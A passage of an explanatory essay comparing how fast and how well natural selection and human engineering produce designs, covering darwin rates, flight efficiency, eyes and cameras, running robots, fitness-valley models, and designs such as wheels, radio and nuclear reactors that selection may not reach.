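
The same conversion, treating each percentage as continuous growth, gives:

| Technology | Improvement per year | In darwins | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and wrinkle removal (estimated from patents) | 1.9% | 19,000 | 36 years |
| Tractor engines | 2.77% | 27,700 | 25 years |
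| Internet transmission | 35.93% | 359,300 | 23 months |
| Fastest of Magee's 28 areas | 65% | 650,000 | 13 months |
| Network management software (estimated from patents) | 228.8% | 2.3 million | 4 months |

An animal trait typically changes at about 660 darwins over fifty years, according to Perreault's fitted line. A technology whose performance doubled every two years over that interval would change more than 500 times faster, and tractor engines would change about 40 times faster. The gap grows with the interval because these technologies kept changing in one direction, as Falconer's mice did. No technology can keep doubling forever, since doubling every two years for a thousand years would multiply performance by a 151-digit number.

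Comparing 350,000 darwins with 660 is risky, though, because the first figure describes performance and the second describes body form. A computer chip can become a million times faster without changing size, but a leg can't become a million times longer. A finch's beak might crack seeds much better after a small change in depth, but the rate in darwins would reflect only the change in depth. The choice of measurement matters even within one animal. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight increases eightfold, so the rate in darwins is three times as high for weight as for length.

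Magee's group also tracks the best device available at each date, while biologists average over a population. Tracking the record-holding horse at each date would give different results from tracking the average horse. Nagy and colleagues included any technology with at least ten years of unbroken data, which probably favours products that succeeded.

### Why these rates do not isolate foresight

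Culture clearly lets people change what they make and where they live faster than genes would allow a mammal with twenty-year generations to change its body. The measured advantage ranges from about six times to several hundred times, depending on the comparison. None of these studies tests Yudkowsky's ratio of several billion to one, because that ratio concerns the time needed to produce a new mechanism with many interdependent parts, rather than to lengthen an arrowhead or make beer cheaper.

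The rates also combine the effects of everything that might make designers fast. An arrowhead can improve because its maker predicted what a new shape would do, because he copied a luckier neighbour, or because more makers were trying things. Falconer's mice show how much selecting toward a steady goal can change a population without any prediction of which genes will help. Assuming four generations a year and the variation Gingerich treats as typical for mammals, the mice changed at roughly 66,000 darwins, more than twice the rate of the tractor engines, though only for 23 generations.

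Modern cost data have the same problem. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units made doubles, perhaps because people learn by making things. The main rival view is that cost falls with time. Nagy and colleagues found that both rules forecast costs about equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead, because total production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls by 10% a year while total production grows by 20%, then each doubling of production goes with a fall in cost of about 33%, and the same figures fit both rules. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military production in the Second World War that separated the two effects. Experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in cost, but neither is a measure of foresight.

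An experiment could isolate the effect of foresight by keeping everything else equal. For example, two teams could try to make the same enzyme work faster, with the same laboratory test and a limit of a thousand variants each. One team would choose its variants from what it knew about the enzyme's structure, and the other would choose at random. Any consistent difference in their results would come from prediction. The slider experiments by Derex's team did something similar, but with a much simpler problem.

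With complete records of the designs engineers tried, including the failures, researchers could compare engineers' results with random search, which could also test Campbell's theory. To compare design with selection, biologists would also have to measure what organisms can do, such as how far a bird flies on a given amount of energy, over the same number of years as machines are measured.

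## How evolved and engineered abilities compare

Rates in darwins don't measure how well a design works. Comparing performance requires a task that both animals and machines do, such as flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is mass times distance per unit of energy, used earlier for the Wright brothers' aeroplanes, and the second is distance per unit of energy.

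### Flight

These are the study's average estimates for most of the flyers:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| P-51 Mustang (Second World War fighter) | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Vickers Vimy (First World War bomber) | 0.17 | 0.038 |
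| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

On the first measure, the plausible range is 1.4 to 3.0 for the albatross and 0.39 to 0.83 for the 747, so the albatross scores about 2 to 8 times as high. On the second, the monarch butterfly scores 3,000 to 20,000 times as high as the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, says "Evolution mostly won" and that a monarch can probably fly 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

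The second measure is the first divided by the flyer's mass, so it favours light flyers. The study's figures imply that the monarch weighs about 0.6 grams and the model aeroplane nearly 4 kilograms. This difference in weight gives the butterfly an advantage of about 6,000 times on the second measure, and its higher score on the first adds less than a factor of two. The 747 scores three times as high as the monarch on the first measure but 170 million times lower on the second, because it weighs around 290 tonnes. Tiny drones would be a better comparison for a butterfly, but AI Impacts found no data on them.

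The albatross's lead on the first measure also needs explaining. In level flight through still air, lift equals weight, and the energy needed is drag multiplied by distance. It follows that

mass × distance / energy = (lift / drag) × efficiency / g

where efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that pushes the flyer forward, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With typical values for a 747, a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and an efficiency of 35%, the formula gives 0.61, the same as the study's average. An albatross with a ratio of 20, and muscles that turn a quarter of its food energy into forward work, would score only 0.51. To reach 2.2 in still air it would need a ratio of about 22 and muscles that wasted nothing.

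Most of its score must therefore come from the wind. AI Impacts notes that both animals use air currents and that the scores don't count this energy. Using the wind is a skill, but glider pilots have it too and have flown about 3,000 km without fuel. The study excluded gliders because it considered only self-powered flyers.

AI Impacts treats its results as weak evidence. It chose the cases informally, and none of the flyers evolved or was designed solely to do well on these measures. The Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person across the English Channel, and a real albatross has to do much besides fly.

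In the same table, the 747-400, which first flew 85 years after the Wright Flyer, is about 15 times as efficient, so efficiency doubled every 22 years on average. Most of the gain came early. Efficiency rose fourfold in the roughly fifteen years between the Flyer and the Vimy, but only 1.6-fold in the nearly fifty years between the Mustang and the 747-400. These aircraft were built for different purposes, so comparing them gives an imperfect measure of progress, and the study includes no airliner newer than the 1980s.

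Birds have been flying for about 150 million years. If the first birds were no more efficient than the Wright Flyer, and the albatross's ancestors improved steadily after that, their efficiency doubled about every 26 million years. Machines would then have improved more than a million times faster, though they remain less efficient than the albatross by this measure. This estimate is very rough, because nobody knows how well early birds flew, and birds may have made most of their gains early and then stopped improving, as aeroplanes seem to be doing.

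### Speed, payload and gliding

A 747 cruises at about 900 km an hour with several hundred people on board, and no bird comes close to that speed or capacity. The freighter version can take off with fuel and cargo weighing almost as much as the empty plane, whereas a harpy eagle can lift about three-quarters of its own weight. But aeroplanes were useless for delivering a small parcel to one address. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) notes in *More than MACs* that carrier pigeons did this job for centuries before there were drones.

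Gliding is a fairer comparison, because birds and small drones can be about the same size and the result doesn't depend on engines or muscles. A glider's lift-to-drag ratio is the number of metres it travels forward for each metre it sinks. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, collected all the published ratios they could find and found no clear winner, though they had expected one.

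The most reliable lift-to-drag ratios for birds come from live ones gliding in wind tunnels, where a swift and a jackdaw each reached about 13. Most comparable drones had ratios between 3 and 14, but one built to monitor volcanoes reached 18 and a hand-launched glider reached 24. Theoretical estimates for albatrosses are higher than the wind-tunnel results for birds, but two methods gave estimates 40% apart, and nobody has flown an albatross in a wind tunnel to check them.

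Birds do seem to outperform aircraft when wings are small and slow. At that scale air behaves as if it were stickier, and it tends to separate from a smooth wing, which increases drag. Harvey and Inman found a published figure for only one comparable drone. Its ratio was 3, far below those of the swift, jackdaw and falcon that glide in similar conditions. But the drone was a cheap, disposable glider that had to stack in a box, so it doesn't show the best that engineers could do.

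### How long an eye takes to evolve

In the 1990s, creationists claimed that natural selection would need many billions of years to make an eye. Zimmer (2026) reports that this annoyed Dan-E. Nilsson, a Swedish neurobiologist, enough to work out an estimate. *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch then sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms. Each small change lets the eye detect more detail.

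They divided the sequence into 1,829 changes of 1% each, in quantities such as length, width and protein density. Multiplied together, these come to a change of about 80 million times. They then assumed that selection shifts the average by only 0.005% per generation:

generations = ln(80,000,000) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

For a small animal with one generation a year, that is less than 400,000 years. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* stresses that this is a theoretical model, not the simulation people sometimes call it.

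The estimate uses a pessimistic figure for how much selection achieves in one generation, but it assumes that selection favours sharper vision in every generation. A change of 0.005% a year is about 50 darwins. That is close to Perreault's figure for animals over a thousand years, but few fossil lineages have sustained a similar rate for 364,000 years.

The model also covers only the eye's shape, but the proteins that bend or absorb light and the nerves that use the image had to evolve too. In *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, Chang, Abalusi and colleagues built a tool for varying the assumptions. Their preliminary results supported the original figure, but they recommended adding the neural circuitry to the model. Nilsson himself told Zimmer that the estimate is "not precise in any way at all" and shows only that there was plenty of time for eyes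 to evolve.

In 2026 Nilsson and others proposed a fuller history of vertebrate eyes, beginning about 560 million years ago with a single light-sensitive patch on top of the head. Fossils from 518 million years ago show eyes with lenses. If the proposal is right, lensed eyes took up to about 40 million years to evolve from that patch, a hundred times as long as in the model, though the animals may have had little use for sharper sight during much of that time.

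Every step in the model is useful by itself, so the model doesn't test Yudkowsky's figure of several million years for parts that depend on one another.

### Eyes and cameras

In *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, Skorka and Joseph (2011) compared the eye with 24 image sensors and found the sensors were behind by 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 40 to 30,000 times. The sensors' main weaknesses were in recording dim scenes and in dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light a sensor can handle.

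*Human Eye Visual Hyperacuity* (2017) gives the dynamic range of a later set of cameras as 53 to 73 decibels, so the brightest light they could capture in one exposure was about 450 to 4,500 times the dimmest. The eye works from very low light up to full daylight, a far wider range, but it takes many minutes to adjust fully to the dark. A camera can also change its exposure between a night scene and a beach, so comparing the eye's whole range with a camera's single exposure overstates the gap.

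The centre of the human retina has about 147,000 cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, per square millimetre. Many phone cameras now have pixels less than a micrometre wide, which means over a million per square millimetre. Cone density falls steeply away from the centre of the retina, so most of what we see at any moment is blurred.

Cameras can film thousands of frames a second, far too fast for a human eye to follow, but this takes a lot of energy. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) explains that ordinary sensors send out every pixel of every frame, often to a graphics processor that uses a lot of power. Some newer sensors send only changes in brightness, an idea engineers took from biology. Others process the image on the chip and can run at over a thousand frames a second on less than a watt.

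### Muscles, motors and running robots

Burden and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared animals and robots part by part. Some of their figures are:

| Part | Unit | Animal | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy store, after conversion losses | kWh/kg | Fat: 6.7 | Battery: 0.2; petrol: 2.7 |
| Power the energy source can deliver | kW/kg | Metabolism: 1.2 | Battery: 10.9; petrol engine: 0.2 |
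| Power from muscle or motor | W/kg | 50 to 350 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Stiffness for its weight | MPa·m³/kg | Bone: 9.7 | Carbon fibre: 71 |

CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) reported that animals, including people, could outrun comparable robots in almost all cases. Yet the machine parts matched or beat the animal ones in most respects other than energy storage, for which fat is excellent. Burden's team concluded that animals have the advantage because their parts work together better.

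That result lasted about two years for human runners on a prepared course. Only 6 of 21 robots finished Beijing's first robot half-marathon in 2025 (Smithsonian magazine, *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, 2026), and all six took more than two and a half hours (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). In April 2026 the winning robot took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. That August a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). Within days the robot record was 8.86 seconds (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026).

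Robots became about three times as fast over a half-marathon in one year, though early gains in a new event are often large. They are still slower than a cheetah, which can run 100 metres in about six seconds. A race on a flat course also doesn't test agility or sturdiness, two of the three respects in which Burden's team found animals ahead. The third was range, and a four-legged robot has since run a marathon on one battery charge in four hours and twenty minutes, a respectable time for an amateur (Krywko, 2026, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*).

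### Leaves and solar panels

Crops typically turn a few per cent of the sunlight they receive into plant matter, and the theoretical limit is about 6%. Ordinary solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity, and the best experimental cells reach about 39% in normal sunlight. But plants also store the energy. If a factory turned a panel's electricity into fuel at 40% efficiency, a 22% panel would store about 9% of the sunlight, so its lead over crops would shrink to a factor of two or three.

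Leaves do better if efficiency is measured before the losses from making sugar and running the plant. At that stage, they can turn up to 28% of the energy in sunlight into the short-lived molecules that power the cell. Plants also build themselves quickly. The fastest duckweeds, tiny floating plants, double their mass in little more than a day, while a solar panel needs roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used.

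### Brains and computers

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that people and language models use per word. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses about 20 watts, or about 6 joules a word. The twelve language models he considered used less than that on current Nvidia chips. The word is an awkward unit for this comparison because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer, and a person may think for an hour before speaking.

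Olin-Ammentorp therefore makes a second estimate from the brain's connections. With 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, each passing a signal 0.7 times a second on average, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Of 170 AI chips, most fall below that range, but some that use low-precision numbers approach or exceed it. If current trends continue, a multiplication on a chip could take no more energy than a synaptic signal within about a decade. This comparison treats a synapse as a simple multiplier, which he admits is a crude simplification.

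The models' low energy per word depends on serving many people at once. Moving a model's stored numbers out of memory takes a lot of energy, but the chip can do it once for a whole batch of requests. If that shared step takes k joules, each request adds m joules, and there are b requests in the batch, then

energy per request = m + k / b

A model serving one person would bear all of k, whereas a brain is efficient even though it serves only its owner. Olin-Ammentorp also estimates that the brain's long-term capacity is 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest chip in his survey.

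The energy comparison for learning also depends on sharing. A person's whole body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Larger models take thousands of megawatt-hours, enough to keep dozens of people alive for 25 years. But people can copy a trained model, unlike an educated brain, so the energy used to train it can be spread across many copies.

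### Growth, repair and self-copying

These measures all leave out an organism's ability to build, repair and reproduce itself. A wandering albatross grows from a half-kilogram egg into a bird of about ten kilograms in less than a year, on a diet of fish and squid. It replaces worn feathers, heals small wounds and breeds with a mate. A 747 cannot reproduce, and it needs a factory, thousands of suppliers and regular maintenance.

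The choice of test can decide the comparison, since nearly every machine would score zero if the test required self-copying, and every animal would if it required carrying 400 passengers to Tokyo. Guzey satirises this sort of test by concluding that aeroplanes can't change travel or war because they don't match the abilities of a young bird.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would suit people just as well. An albatross that wastes energy has to catch more fish and may starve, whereas an airline can buy more fuel, and will if passengers pay for the speed. Animals should therefore do well on energy efficiency, and engineers have failed to beat them partly because customers wanted other things, such as speed.

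### What a fair sample would look like

AI Impacts picked the albatross and the monarch because both are famous for flying long distances. They are exceptional among thousands of bird species and well over a hundred thousand species of butterflies and moths, so they are weak evidence of how well natural selection usually does. AI Impacts compared them with nine machines, including several it says it added "for reasons that are now obscure".

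AI Impacts also once planned a broader survey. Its page, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, lists 32 candidate problems, such as jumping, pumping blood, sticking to surfaces and detecting sound. For each problem, the plan was to find how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match it and double it. That would measure both how well engineered solutions perform and how fast they improve, but the page has no results.

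Even this list favours things that animals are known for doing well. It leaves out radio and nuclear power, which have no counterpart in organisms, as well as healing wounds and fighting infection, for which engineers have built little that works without a living body. A fairer method would draw some problems at random from a list of what organs do and others from a list of industrial products, and would count the lack of a solution on one side as a result. Researchers would choose the measures before looking up any numbers, compare designs of similar size, and include the energy needed to build each one as well as to run it. They would also need the best performance in each decade, which engineers often record but fossils seldom preserve.

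## Designs that selection cannot reach and engineers can

No organism has grown a nuclear reactor or a radio transmitter, but engineers have built both. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky suggests that people can do things that natural selection probably couldn't do in the expected lifetime of the universe. If he is right, selection is not only slow but would never produce some designs.

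*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument about gene A and gene B to larger sets. If a mechanism needs five genes and 10% of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, so even a huge advantage from the full set would do almost nothing to spread the genes.

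### A valley two mutations wide

Biologists picture the problem as a landscape. Each point is a possible set of genes, its height is fitness, and neighbouring points are one mutation apart. Selection moves a population uphill until any one mutation would lower its fitness. The population is then on a peak, though perhaps a low one. A fitness valley is a set of intermediate forms between the current design and a better one, each less fit than the current design.

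In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculate how long a population without sex takes to cross a fitness valley. For example, the first of two mutations might give its carriers 1% fewer offspring, while both together give 3% more. In a population of a million, a particular mutation would arise about once every hundred generations at Yudkowsky's error rate.

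The first mutation's line shrinks by 1% a generation on average, so it leaves about 100 carriers in total before it dies out. Each carrier has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of producing a double mutant, which has about a 3% chance of spreading. (The chance is s here, not 2s, because offspring numbers vary more in this model.) The chance that any one first mutation leads to success is therefore

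100 × 0.00000001 × 0.03 = 0.00000003

or 3 in 100 million. At one attempt every hundred generations, the average wait is 3.3 billion generations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is about three-quarters of the age of the Earth.

The model gives very different waits for other first mutations and larger populations:

| Effect of the first mutation alone | Wait in a population of 1 million | Wait in a population of 1 billion |
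|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 million generations | 23,000 generations |
| 1% fewer offspring | 3.3 billion | 3.3 million |
| 10% fewer offspring | 33 billion | 33 million |

If the first of two required mutations is harmless, the pair can arise sooner, because the first occasionally spreads by chance to tens of thousands of carriers, which gives the second many more chances to occur alongside it. A billion bacteria that divide every twenty minutes could acquire both mutations this way in under a year.

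### How populations get across

Very small populations can cross a fitness valley by drift, random change in how common a variant is. Among 100 individuals, chance largely outweighs a 1% disadvantage, so the first mutation sometimes spreads to everyone and the second can follow later. In the model, the wait is about 200 million generations, much shorter than for a population of a million. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, show that splitting a large population into small groups can therefore speed up a crossing. Individuals must move between groups rarely enough for the groups to evolve separately, but often enough for a successful design to spread.

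Crossing a wider fitness valley takes more mutations. Requiring a third mutation makes success about 40 times less likely at these rates if every intermediate is harmless and the population is large enough, but about a million times less likely if each intermediate reduces fitness by 1%.

Sex can make a deep valley almost impossible to cross, because it breaks up useful pairs of mutations when they are on different chromosomes. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, find that the wait then grows exponentially with population size, roughly as

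e^(Nδ²/s)

where N is the population, δ is the cost of one mutation alone and s is the advantage of the pair. With a million individuals, a 1% cost and a 3% advantage, the exponent is about 3,300, so the wait in generations is a number with hundreds of digits at least. But if the genes are close together on one chromosome, sex can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude, because it can combine mutations from two parents and seldom separates them again.

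These calculations assume that conditions stay the same. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* explains that constant selection tends to drive a population up the nearest peak and then makes that peak hard to leave. When conditions vary, an intermediate may be useful for a while and become more common. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) excludes this possibility by assuming that intermediates are unfit in every phase. Some microbes can also change state without changing their DNA. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* models a case in which the first mutation does no harm in the alternative state, which shortens the wait by many orders of magnitude.

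Selection can also reach a new design through parts that first did another job. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or attracted mates, before any animal flew with them. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations. The bacteria already had a protein for taking up citrate without oxygen, and a copying error placed a spare copy of its gene beside a genetic switch that stays on when oxygen is present.

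But spare copies of a gene don't guarantee a new function. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers gave *E. coli* one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and selected for a new colour. The bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but didn't consistently reach the new colour faster. Often one copy broke before it became useful.

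Populations do cross fitness valleys in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* cites pairs of mutations that are harmful individually but useful together in cancers, microbes and the viruses behind pandemic waves. Most of these populations are huge and reproduce quickly, so they provide little evidence about smaller, slower-breeding populations such as giraffes.

### How often selection gets stuck

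Whether a population gets trapped depends on how much its genes interact. Theorists often study this with the NK model, in which a population starts with a random genome and accumulates useful mutations one at a time until no single change helps. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) summarises the model's two extreme cases for a genome of 5 million letters, a typical size for a bacterium.

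If no sites interact, the best letter at each site doesn't depend on the rest of the genome. A random genome has the best letter at about a quarter of its sites. Selection corrects the other 3.75 million or so, and the population always reaches the best possible genotype.

If every site interacts with every other, one mutation gives the whole genome a new fitness unrelated to the old one. The expected number of useful mutations before adaptation stops is about

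ln(3L − 1) = ln(14,999,999) ≈ 17

where L is the number of sites. Each letter can change to any of three others, so a genome has 3L neighbours, or 15 million. Each useful mutation typically cuts the share of genomes that are better still by a factor of about e. After 17 such steps, fewer than one genome in 20 million is better, so probably none of the neighbours is. Even a genome of three billion letters would stop after about 23.

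Real genomes lie between these extremes. If every site interacted fully, offspring with a single new mutation would be no more like their parents in fitness than a random string of DNA, and almost all of them would die. But the effects of mutations often depend on other genes, so sites are not fully independent either.

Papkou et al. (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured one small region directly. They edited nine letters of an *E. coli* gene and tested more than 260,000 versions, nearly every possible combination, in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks. If each letter's effect depended fully on all the others, one version in 28 would be a peak, which would give thousands. The highest peaks were also easy to reach, partly because many versions lay on their slopes (Quanta Magazine, *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness*, 2023).

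Simulations of folding RNA give a similar result. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, on average more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness under RNA's normal pairing rules. The theoretical paper *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) finds that even on a random landscape, a high peak is likely to be accessible if a path may cross one valley.

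This makes it harder to argue that selection generally gets stuck after a few steps. But changing nine letters of an existing gene is a much smaller change than building a new mechanism with a hundred parts, and nobody has mapped a fitness landscape that large.

### Why animals have no wheels

Selection may fail to produce a design because the intermediate forms would be less fit, but also because organisms can't grow it or have no use for it. Wheels are the usual example of a missing design, though biologists know of three cases in which selection produced a freely turning rotor, all of them molecular. In ATP synthase, which is found in nearly all cells, flowing protons turn a rotor that helps make the cell's fuel. Bacteria swim with a rotating tail, and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, seem to have evolved one separately. Parts of ATP synthase resemble ring-shaped proteins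 that unwind DNA, so it may have evolved by combining parts that had other functions.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post looked for larger examples of wheels in nature. One suggested the mantis shrimp, which rolls its whole body, but nobody could name an animal with a wheel on an axle.

One obstacle to evolving a wheel is that an animal would have to grow it. Blood vessels and nerves would twist and tear if they crossed a joint that turned without limit. Molecular rotors avoid this problem because their parts need neither. An animal might make a wheel from dead material such as horn, but it would have to grow the wheel attached and then break it free, and it could not repair the wheel afterwards.

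Wheels are also less useful without roads. A rigid wheel can't roll up a step as high as its own radius, and traders in much of the Middle East abandoned carts for over a thousand years and used camels instead. Large wheels may be absent in nature because they are hard to grow and of little use, even if no fitness valley stood in the way, so their absence is weak evidence that selection was stuck.

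### Metal, radio and nuclear power

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why animals don't eat iron ore and grow iron plates. They point out that the forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. A mutation can therefore alter a protein slightly and leave it working, while a change to a tightly bonded structure is less likely to produce anything useful. They acknowledge exceptions, such as bone and the lignin in wood.

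Chemistry is at least as large an obstacle. Turning ore into iron takes a great deal of energy, and bare iron rusts in a wet body. Limpets do have iron minerals in their teeth, and one deep-sea snail has iron sulphide on its scales. Some spider silk, which is made of protein, is about as strong as steel and far lighter. Metal armour would also have to be useful enough to make up for its weight in an animal that can already grow and repair shell or bone.

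Radio is a clearer example of the valley. Transmitting is useless until other animals can receive the signal, and selection won't favor receivers unless there is already something worth receiving. Animals escaped this problem with light and sound because eyes and ears were already useful for detecting food and predators. Natural radio waves come mostly from lightning and the sky, and would do little to help an animal find food or notice a predator. Salt water also absorbs radio waves strongly, so radio would have been even less useful to animals in the sea.

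Nuclear power is the best candidate for a design that natural selection can't reach. A chain reaction can't sustain itself below a minimum amount of fuel, so a creature that collected a little more uranium than its parents would gain no extra power and might poison itself. Geological processes did once concentrate enough uranium, at Oklo in Gabon, where deposits ran as natural reactors about two billion years ago. Some bacteria deep underground live on hydrogen that ordinary radioactive decay releases from water, so organisms can use nuclear energy indirectly. But there is no obvious series of useful steps from using that hydrogen to building a reactor, and the heat and radiation would be dangerous to any organism that grew one.

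### The giraffe's nerve

The route of the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box, is an inherited flaw. In a giraffe, the nerve runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. Its counterpart in fish ran straight to the gills. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, signals take ten to twenty times longer than necessary, and a shorter route would need several simultaneous mutations, each useless alone.

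Human anatomy suggests that the valley may not be so deep. In somewhat under 1% of people, the right nerve takes the direct route, usually because a nearby artery developed differently, and most of them never notice. The left nerve, which has the longer loop, almost never does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that giraffes may also gain very little from faster signals to the throat. If so, selection might not favor a direct route even if one mutation could produce it.

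Eyes show how much the results of selection depend on the starting point. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the fibres behind the cells. Selection can therefore produce the octopus arrangement, but perhaps not from a vertebrate eye.

### Engineers' own valleys

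Engineers inherit awkward designs too. George Stephenson gave his railways the track width of the wagonways at northern English collieries, and most of the world's main lines still use almost exactly that width. In trials in the 1840s, trains on Isambard Kingdom Brunel's much wider track performed better, but Stephenson's was already more common. This is somewhat like a fitness valley, because a railway with a better width loses money if its trains can't run on its neighbours' tracks.

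People can agree to accept a worse arrangement temporarily to reach a better one. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail inwards along about 11,500 miles of track in two days, after months of altering wheels and preparing the track. Every intermediate state was worse than the start or the finish, but the companies knew what they would gain. Natural selection can't favor a harmful change because of its later benefits. Engineers can weigh those benefits against the expense of switching, and they often leave bad standards in place because switching would be too expensive.

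### Circuits that surprised their makers

Random variation and selection can also produce designs that engineers would not have tried. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using no more than 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Each cell reacts in billionths of a second, far faster than the tones repeat, so a designer would normally want a clock to time the tones.

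The computer began with 50 random circuits, tested each on the real chip and bred new ones from the best, with random mutations. After about 3,500 generations, it had one that worked almost perfectly. When Thompson looked for the parts that mattered, he found cells that had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit performed worse if he held them at a fixed value. They were probably affecting their neighbours through physical effects in the chip that digital designers deliberately ignore.

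As a result, the circuit worked well only over a range of about 10°C and did worse on another part of the same chip. Engineers avoid relying on such effects so that a design will work on every chip.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, got an even stranger result a few years later. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* recounts how they used an evolutionary program to connect transistors, keeping the arrangements whose output came closest to a regular wave. They expected it to produce an oscillator, the standard circuit for generating such a wave. The resulting circuit produced a steady wave, but they could find no oscillator in it. The circuit was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up faint radio signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified.

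So selection can produce a radio receiver, at least from transistors in a room with a useful signal. This fits the explanation that animals lack radio partly because they had nothing worth receiving. The evolved circuit would have failed in a room without computers, where an engineer's oscillator would still have worked.

In the comments on his 2007 post, Yudkowsky accepted that such programs compete with people at adjusting a shape to meet many requirements and at writing very short algorithms. He thought they failed at anything larger because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Both Sussex circuits were small, so they don't contradict him.

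### Why reach is different from speed

The speed ratio is the time selection needs to produce a design divided by the time a designer needs. If selection would never produce a reactor, the ratio can't be calculated for reactors. Treating it as infinite doesn't help, because one infinite ratio would make the average infinite for any set of designs that included it, whatever the other ratios were.

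Cynthia Kenyon's remark about the graduate student has this problem. She spoke of things that evolution could *not* do in a billion years, so nine trillion to one is at best a minimum for those tasks and doesn't indicate the ratio for tasks that both evolution and engineers can do. The same problem arises when only evolution has succeeded. Engineers have not built a self-copying machine the size of a butterfly, and counting that as a ratio of zero would be just as unhelpful.

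It makes more sense to compare speeds only for designs that both selection and engineers have reached, and to count the others separately. Which designs selection can reach still depends on the time available. The valley that takes a million individuals 3.3 billion generations to cross is out of reach for an animal with one generation a year that must adapt to an ice age, but a billion bacteria could cross it in little more than a century.

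### What would show that a design is out of reach

The absence of a design, even after a long search, is poor evidence that selection cannot reach it. If researchers had stopped the *E. coli* experiment at 20,000 generations, they might reasonably have concluded that the bacteria couldn't evolve to use citrate when oxygen was present, an ability they later evolved.

A better test would start from the finished design. Biologists could edit an organism's genes to produce the design, which would show whether the organism can grow it. They could then let the edited organisms compete with ordinary ones under natural conditions. If the edited ones left more offspring, uselessness couldn't explain why the design is absent in nature. The biologists could also remove the changes one at a time and in combination, to see whether every route from the original to the design passes through a fitness valley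 too deep for a population of that size to cross in the time available.

Ten changes give 1,024 combinations, which is feasible to test in microbes, but a hundred give about 10^30, which is too many to test. Even a complete test would cover only routes made of those changes, under the conditions of the experiment. Selection might reach the same design by a longer route, through parts that the final design no longer contains or an environment that no longer exists. For complex designs, the most convincing evidence that selection cannot reach them would be a physical reason why every partial version must fail. The minimum amount of fuel that a reactor needs comes close to being such a reason.

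## How far fast design depends on cheap testing

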